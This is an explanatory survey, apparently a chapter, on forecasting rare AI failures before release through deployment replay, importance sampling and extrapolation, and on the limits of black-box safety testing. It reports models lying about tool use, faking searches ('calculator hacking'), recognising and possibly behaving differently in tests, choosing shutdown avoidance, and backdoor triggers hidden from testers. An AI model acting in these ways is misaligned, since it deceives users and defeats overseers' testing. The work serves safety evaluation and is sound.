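Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate speech, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool use.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release. It revised them after release because it had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real failure rates they would be compared with.

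The simulation was best at predicting the direction of change. In the nine categories that have challenging prompts, when a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, it was correct for 84% of such changes.

The 92% and 54% come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts got 7. Three of the six cases the challenging prompts missed were for extremism, where these prompts produced no failures with any of the models and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the challenging prompts got 7. For changes smaller than 1.5 times, the simulation got 8 of 14 right and the challenging prompts got 9.

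Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
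|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common. At 10 million replies a day, the forecast would have been 170 cases a day, and the actual number would have been 3,520.

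Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. A developer can't use this difference to decide when to trust a forecast, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

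Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and actual rates across the three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

The simulation beat the rates estimated from challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't count this result as a confirmation because it found two errors after seeing the outcomes, and correcting them weakened the case for the simulation. One error was a GPT-5.2 rate for fabricating facts, mistyped as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

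### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running it then. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

Williams and colleagues assumed that the search would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, the search can rule out missed behaviours with rates above 2.86 per 100,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would occur 20 times on average, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. Even if there were ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. If the search could recognise a new behaviour from one example, the same calculation would rule out rates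 above 0.76 per 100,000. If it sometimes overlooks a behaviour that occurs ten times, the limit should be higher than 2.86 per 100,000.

### Errors from the environment and from the inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live product, or because users of the new model send different messages. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations.

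Suppose GPT-5.4 fails 10 times per 100,000 on GPT-5.2's old conversations, 12 times on its own conversations and 30 times in real use. The change in inputs accounts for a factor of 12/10 = 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 30/12 = 2.5, which multiply to give the threefold error. In other cases, one error raises the estimate and the other lowers it, so they partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation reproduced the environment imperfectly. With a perfect reproduction, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, instead of 21 for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve live users. OpenAI has since corrected this.

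Before releasing a new model, a developer can check the test environment by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing its failure rates in the replays with those in real use. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deceiving users.

For its GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same old conversations and compared their simulated rates, so that some errors would cancel. The comparison predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. But on challenging prompts of the same type, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5. Real traffic could show which result was right, if the measurements stay comparable. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had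 changed the simulation too much.

A developer can reduce the error from changing inputs by using the most recent conversations. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, failure rates varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt, so the evidence for using only recent data is suggestive.

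### Replaying the work of agents

The environment is much harder to reproduce for agents because their results depend on files, programs and websites that keep changing. An unreleased agent with access to the live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second model simulate the tools. That model is given the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

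Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

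OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method on 54,218 employee tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The judge picked the simulated run as real 42.6% of the time, so it could still sometimes tell simulated runs from real ones. OpenAI notes that its employees' tasks differ from customers', so the result does not directly measure safety outside the company.

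### Can models tell a replay from real use?

Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it, and traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. They also used monitors to search the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
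|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, about as often as real ones. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do. Obvious clues that a conversation was a test included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

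GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in that comparison. The comparison that matters before a release is harder, because a new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the identity of the model that wrote a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like other models judged it to be. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages didn't remove this effect.

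The twelve models in that study were fairly good at spotting tests. Given one test and one real conversation, they would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. Among each company's models, the newest was the best at it.

In 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning suggested that it thought it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so this result is only partly reassuring.

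Testers can also look for the source of the clues. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took real coding tasks from staff use of Claude Code at Britain's AI Security Institute and ran them through the institute's test software. If a model mistakes one of these real tasks for a test, the software is probably the source of the clues. Another method, LURE, adds a test question to the end of a real agent conversation. This makes a hard prompt more realistic, but a tester still chose the last question, so the result doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

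### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside auditors don't usually have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%.

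Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge categories of misaligned behaviour. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for those categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Individual forecasts can be much worse than these averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the sample includes little that resembles a long task with tools.

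WildChat is more useful for comparing companies' models, since everyone can use the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They aren't sure why. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about serious misalignment, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary failings. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

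### What replay misses

A replay represents only the traffic it draws from. The ChatGPT study left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with temporary chats, business accounts and developers using the API. It also left out every conversation with an attached file. If a medical chatbot misread micrograms only in photographs of labels, a replay that left out attachments could never reveal the flaw.

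Reweighting shows how much the missing traffic can matter. Suppose the replay covers 70% of use and predicts 2 failures per 100,000, while the other 30% of use has an unmeasured rate of 20. The overall rate is then

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 per 100,000,

nearly four times the forecast.

Past conversations also can't include uses that don't exist yet. People may give a more capable model harder jobs, and a new tool creates situations no earlier user could have faced. The four GPT-5 releases were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn that the forecasts may not hold after a sudden change in a model's abilities.

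Finally, the sample has to be large enough for the failure to appear. The flaw in the running example, which shows on 1 query in 50,000, would have a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 200,000 replayed replies. But if a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a million replays include it is only

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = 9.5%.

At 10 million conversations a day, users would run into that failure about once a day. Testers would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and OpenAI doesn't expect its current simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the bias afterwards. This would help only if the old conversations contain the trigger.

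## Estimating failures too rare for the sample

A tester who uses plain sampling, including replay, learns little about a failure until it occurs, which can take millions of runs. Two main methods do better. In extrapolation, the tester measures how close ordinary queries come to failing and extends the trend to rarer queries. In importance sampling, the tester runs extra tests on the inputs that fail most and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

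Each method adds an assumption that plain sampling doesn't need. Extrapolation assumes that the trend continues past the data, and importance sampling assumes that the tester can find some failures to start from.

### Measuring near misses

A query that fails once in ten runs and a query that fails once in a million will both probably pass a single test. A tester who measures their elicitation probabilities can tell them apart and see which queries came close to failing.

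Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a single run can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, once with random sampling turned off and then 10,000 times with it on.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
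| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may be due to the grader, which was also a language model. If it wrongly flagged just 1 safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer by mistake. The low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest its error rate was lower than that on their answers, but even a very accurate grader needs checking at this scale.

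### Extending the trend

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities from at most 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst query among tens of thousands. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability e(x) of each test query x.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln e(x)), which rises as e(x) rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest stands for a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the second highest for 2 in 1,000, and so on.
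4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the frequency.
5. Extend the line to a frequency of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high value x is roughly exp(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of that chance therefore falls in a straight line as x rises. Jones and colleagues chose this pattern partly by analogy with how regularly a language model's errors shrink as its training grows. That makes the line a reasonable guess, but they don't prove that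 elicitation scores must follow it.

Suppose a test finds that the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln e(x) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the score follows a straight line, −ln e(x) falls by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

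| Number of queries | −ln e(x) for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |

So among 100,000 queries, the tester should expect one that fails about once in 60 runs. Running each test query once would almost certainly have produced no failures.

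Jones and colleagues also used the line to forecast how many queries exceed a chosen elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If the line in the example held indefinitely, the failure probability p would be about 1.3 in a million, or about 13 failures a day at 10 million queries a day. But about 90% of p comes from the riskiest 0.1% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries contains only about one of those.

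### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast whether models would reveal how to make or handle 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all since superseded. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

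The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer who gets a forecast of 1 in 10,000 therefore can't treat 1 in 1,000 as the worst case.

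Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error for the worst of 10,000 queries from a factor of about 140 to a factor of about 19.

These experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling any answers. This calculation can measure probabilities as low as 1 in a million, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller trial, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key term. The method's estimates were off by an average factor of 1.5. The failures were much more common than in the main experiments, so this doesn't show that the method is as accurate for rare ones.

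They also tried the method on misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. When no system prompt in the test made the bad choice more than 50% likely, the average error was again a factor of about 1.5. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act.

### When the trend misleads

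Because the line is fitted to ten points, a small change in them can change the forecast a lot. If the top 0.1% of queries in the example had started at 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%. A threefold change in one measurement changes the forecast fivefold, and the effect grows as the line is extended further.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have cost too much. The running example requires four orders of magnitude, from 1,000 test queries to the 10 million that users send each day. The experiments also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so they don't show what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

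A more basic problem is that a flaw may not affect any score in the sample. If the medical chatbot misreads only micrograms and the test has no microgram questions, the ten highest scores reflect other weaknesses, and the line through them gives no information about the flaw.

Repeated sampling also gives many queries an estimated elicitation probability of zero, because they never fail in 100 runs. A probability of zero has no finite score. When fewer than ten queries had failed, Jones and colleagues increased the runs per query from 100 to 500.

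### Testing where failures are common

Importance sampling uses the same kind of weights that let one set of tests serve several hospitals. Suppose nurses use all 100,000 prompts on the hospital form equally often, and 20 of the prompts, all for one of the 50 drugs, always fail. A developer who tests 10,000 prompts at random finds two failures on average. If the developer instead draws half the tests from that drug's prompts and half from the whole form, each failing prompt comes up 25.5 times as often, and the developer finds 51 failures on average.

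The raw failure rate is now 0.51%, far above the true rate of 0.02%. To correct it, the developer weights each failure by P/Q, the prompt's share of real use divided by its share of the test. This ratio is 1/25.5 for the failing prompts, so the 51 failures count as two and the estimated rate is 2/10,000, or 0.02%. An estimate based on 51 failures varies much less from sample to sample than one based on two, and random testing would need about 25 times as many tests to match it.

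The saving shrinks quickly if a few failures lie elsewhere. Suppose that only 16 of the 20 failing prompts are for that drug. The other four come up half as often as in random testing, so each one counts double. The developer has an 82% chance of seeing none of them, in which case the estimate will be about 0.016%. If one does turn up, the estimate will be about 0.036%. Random sampling would now need only 2.3 times as many tests as this method.

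### Learning where to test

In practice the developer doesn't know in advance which drug causes trouble. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the cross-entropy method to find this out during the test. Five nines means 99.999% accuracy. At 10 million queries a day, that is 100 failures, compared with 10,000 at 99.9% accuracy. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million plain runs.

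Kim and colleagues used nine school maths problems as templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models made mistakes that clustered heavily:

- Qwen2.5-Math made 86% of its mistakes on one problem about sugar and water when the ratio's water term was 1. It tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for.
- GPT-OSS-20B, at low reasoning effort, made 82% of its mistakes on a problem about juggling balls when a certain fraction was 2/7.
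- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its mistakes on a problem about fruit fields when the area was 35. It got 35 × 43 wrong, for example.

These are among the clearest cases. On one problem about popcorn, Gemini's mistakes were spread much more evenly.

The cross-entropy method finds such clusters as follows:

1. Start with a test distribution Q that gives every value of every parameter the same chance.
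2. Draw a batch of inputs from Q, run the model and keep the inputs that fail.
3. If nothing fails, leave Q as it is and draw another batch.
4. Otherwise, work out what share of the failures each value accounts for, weighting each failure by P/Q so that earlier changes to Q don't distort the result.
5. Move Q a tenth of the way towards those shares, and repeat from step 2 for ten rounds in all.
6. Mix Q with the original distribution P, so that between 10% and 50% of tests still come from P and no failure can get an enormous weight.
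7. Draw a final sample from the mixture, add up the weights P/Q of the failures and divide by the number of tests.

The juggling problem has 31 possible fractions, so 2/7 starts with a 3.2% chance. If it accounts for 82% of the failures, the first update raises its chance to

0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 82% = 11%,

and ten updates raise it to about 55%. Moving in small steps protects the tester from committing to a value that happened to fail in one early batch.

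### How many tests it saves

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit problem. Across the 17 combinations of model and problem for which Kim and colleagues reported the largest votes, the median saving was 4.6-fold with 10% of tests drawn from P, and one combination had no saving.

Kim and colleagues counted an input as a failure only if most of the model's several answers to it were wrong. This vote removes random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently. Gemini's saving on the fruit problem grew with the number of answers per vote, from 1.06-fold with four to 2.75-fold with eight and 156-fold with 16. A chatbot user normally gets one answer, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well with single answers.

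The failure rates were also higher than the title suggests. The lowest rate Kim and colleagues estimated was 1.7 in 10,000, which is 17 times the five-nines level. They left out 9 of the 27 combinations because the model made no mistakes on about 100,000 inputs with votes of eight answers, which left no failures for the method to use.

That is a serious limitation for the running example. If the developer ran ten rounds of 10,000 inputs each, there would be a 14% chance that none of them triggered the flaw that shows on 1 query in 50,000, which would leave Q unchanged. The method also requires inputs that the tester can describe with a short list of parameters, so it suits the hospital form but not open conversation.

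When the method finds failures, it also shows the developer which values to fix and can distinguish models that all score above 99.9%. On a problem about fish, for instance, Qwen2.5-Math failed 2.4 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B.

### When no failing input can be found

Wu and Hilton began this line of work for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), calling it low-probability estimation. Researchers had already studied the problem in image recognition. Wu and Hilton asked how often a model would choose a given word as its next one when the input was a random string of a specified kind, such as Python code or Spanish words. They picked words with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs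 of each kind.

Importance sampling was the most accurate approach, but it requires at least one input that produces the rare word. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally. One version splits the activations from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial runs that would produce the rare word, and it is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

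The approach did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. It would have an advantage when searching for an input is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate because every code is about equally likely.

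The experiments used models with at most four layers and single-word outputs, a much simpler setting than judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses another method that works on activations, in the same single-word setting and over the same range of probabilities.

### Importance sampling for a single query

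The same technique can estimate the elicitation probability of one query, which is the figure used for extrapolation. Angell and colleagues sampled answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, instead of choosing different inputs. They made this version by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times less likely under the real model counts as a thousandth of a failure.

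The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial models.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability for Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Only the second number is large enough to check by plain sampling. A low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same request.

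Measuring many wordings gives a better picture. If 1 query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, the chance that 5,000 new queries include at least one like it is

1 − 0.999^5,000 = 99%.

Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to make accurate forecasts of this kind for the other 70%. Their task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the new set was only a little over twice as large as the old one.

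### Whether the induced failures are realistic

An altered model can fail often but in different ways from the real model. For example, steering might make a model swear in strings of gibberish. Those answers show little about how the model ordinarily swears, and their weights are close to zero because the real model would almost never produce them. The estimate is then too low.

In *PosteriorBench* (November 2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues measured how serious this problem is. They sampled 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and searched them for seven kinds of behaviour that a program can recognise, such as swearing, using a Chinese character or mentioning goblins. This gave them 21 tasks with known probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, along with real examples of each behaviour.

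A method passes a task if at least 10% of its answers show the behaviour. The benchmark then scores how closely those answers match the genuine ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number of samples needed for a good estimate of the behaviour's probability is roughly

exp(KL) / (share of answers that show the behaviour).

If half the answers show the behaviour, a KL divergence of 5 means about 300 samples, and a divergence of 10 means about 44,000.

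The simple baseline is to sample the original model until it has shown the behaviour many times, then fine-tune it on those examples. None of the five earlier training methods did better overall. One had a slightly better realism score at its largest budget, but the difference was within the margin of error. Steering passed on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other nine, including all the tasks involving goblins or mentions of ChatGPT. Its success with harmful requests therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work for other behaviours.

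Giving the model a well-chosen system prompt took much less computation than training, but the estimates improved little after about 100,000 runs. The best prompt-based methods misjudged a behaviour's probability by a factor of 20 to 90 on average. The fine-tuning baseline matched their accuracy after about a million runs, and its average error was a factor of four at the largest number of runs tested.

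A million plain runs would include about ten examples of even the rarest behaviour, enough to estimate its probability to within about a third. At that budget, plain sampling is the better choice for a tester who only wants the probability. The other methods are more useful to someone who needs examples to study or is limited to far fewer runs.

### Failures that come in degrees

A tester can also work towards a rare failure in stages if its severity can be measured on a scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves.

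Suppose a tester runs 100 random prompts and keeps the ten with the longest answers. The tester makes small changes to those ten, keeping only changes that leave the answer at least as long as the shortest of them, until there are 100 prompts again. After three rounds of this, 30 of the 100 prompts produce answers longer than the limit. The estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003,

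from about 400 runs. Plain sampling would take over 3,000 runs to find one such answer on average.

The method needs no access to the model's weights, and Eshra and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open-weight models. But they generated their prompts with a mathematical recipe for stringing tokens together instead of taking them from users. They describe the resulting probabilities as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Many failures also have no useful scale. Xun and colleagues point out that an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, so a tester would have to invent a measure of how close it came.

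### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Elicitation probabilities for hundreds of realistic queries, at least ten of them above zero | A forecast of the worst query, or of the total risk, in a larger set | The ten highest scores are unusual, or rarer queries don't follow the trend |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Inputs described by parameters, and some failures to learn from | A failure rate with a margin of error | It never finds a first failure, or misses failures outside the main cluster |
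| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights, and an altered version that fails more often | The elicitation probability of one query | The altered version fails in unrealistic ways, so the estimate is too low |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | The model's weights, and a precisely defined output | A rough probability, even if no input is known to fail | Parts of the activations that it treats as independent are not |
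| Working in stages (Eshra and colleagues) | A scale of severity, and a way to make small changes to inputs | A probability for the chosen set of prompts | The prompts don't resemble real use, or severity has no useful scale |

For the flaw in the running example, the choice depends on how the failures arise. If the developer's 10,000 inputs contain two triggers that each cause a failure one time in ten, running every input 100 times would produce about ten failures on each of those two and none from this flaw on the rest. Two points are too few for extrapolation, but the developer doesn't need it, because

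2/10,000 × 10% = 1 in 50,000,

which is the failure probability, though an estimate based on two triggers is very rough.

If the trigger is rarer but always causes a failure, the 10,000 inputs probably don't include it. The sample then contains no trend to extrapolate and no failures for the cross-entropy method to use. The developer would have to test more inputs, or have a reason to suspect the trigger and test it directly.

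## Judging whether a flaw could escape the tests

The trigger in the running example is hard to find because it is rare both in the tests and in use. A trigger that is rare in the tests but common in use can do far more damage. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives through snow on nearly every trip. Another example is a language model whose tests include few toxic prompts, although some of its users write almost only toxic prompts.

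To work out how wrong a tester can be in such cases, Srivastava compares two models that differ only on trigger inputs. The trigger makes up at most a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of the inputs in use. L is the flawed model's extra loss on trigger inputs. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, L is the increase in the failure rate. The argument is as follows:

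1. Each random test has at most an ε chance of containing the trigger, so m tests all miss it with probability at least (1 − ε)^m.
2. When they all miss it, the two models behave identically, and the tester has no basis for giving them different estimates.
3. In use, the two failure rates differ by at least δL. A single estimate can't be close to both, so it is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of the models.

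Srivastava's proof gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected error of

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

It has a 4 where the steps above suggest a 2 because the proof first converts each estimate into a verdict of "sound" or "flawed", which loses some precision.

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 test input in a million and in half of real queries, the flawed model always fails on it, and the tester runs 100,000 tests. The bound is

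(0.5 × 1 / 4) × 0.999999^100,000 = 0.125 × 0.905 = 0.11.

Whatever method the tester uses, the estimated failure rate for at least one of the two models will be off by 11 percentage points or more on average. A tester who saw no failures would probably apply the rule of three and report a failure rate of at most 3 in 100,000, or 300 failures a day at 10 million daily queries, but the flawed model would fail 5 million times a day. The rule of three gives a correct bound for the mix of inputs in the test, but users send a different mix.

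| Random tests | Chance that they include the trigger | Lower bound on the worst-case expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.046 |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.006 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 0.000006 |

Ten inputs drawn from real use would have a 99.9% chance of including the same trigger.

Less extreme gaps matter too. Suppose a developer tests the medical chatbot on 10,000 questions from schoolchildren, where 1 question in 100,000 mentions micrograms, and then supplies it to the hospital, where 1 in 1,000 does. The chatbot gets 1 in 20 of the microgram questions wrong, so δ is 0.001 and L is 0.05. The bound is only about 1 in 90,000, but at 10 million queries a day that is an error of 113 failures a day.

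### When the tester can choose the inputs

A tester who worries about snow can go and test in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers adaptive testers, who can send any input they like and choose each one in the light of earlier answers. To make their task as hard as possible, the proof scatters the trigger at random. A mathematical function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1 with no visible pattern, and the flawed model fails wherever the number is below ε. Earlier answers then give no clue to where the triggers are, so m queries have at most an mε chance of finding one. The bound becomes

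(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

With the same figures as before, this is 0.00000025 × 0.9, or about 2 in 10 million. That is 500,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. At 10 million queries a day, the error is about two failures a day instead of more than a million.

The bound is so much weaker because a trigger scattered at random makes up, on average, the same share of every mix of inputs. Srivastava points out that hiding the trigger this way can't make it much more common in deployment than in testing. A large gap between the two requires something that links the trigger to real use, such as a snowy region or a person who knows where the trigger is. Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key could put the trigger in every real query while testers without the key would have almost no chance of finding it.

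*Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites a related proof that if a model could be almost any function, no strategy based only on its answers beats uniform random sampling. Both results assume that the tester knows nothing about where the flaw might be. But snowy roads resemble one another, so a tester who finds one failure in snow knows where to look for more. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds describe models built to be as hard to test as possible, and don't imply that ordinary training produces such models.

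### Flaws that appear only in certain contexts

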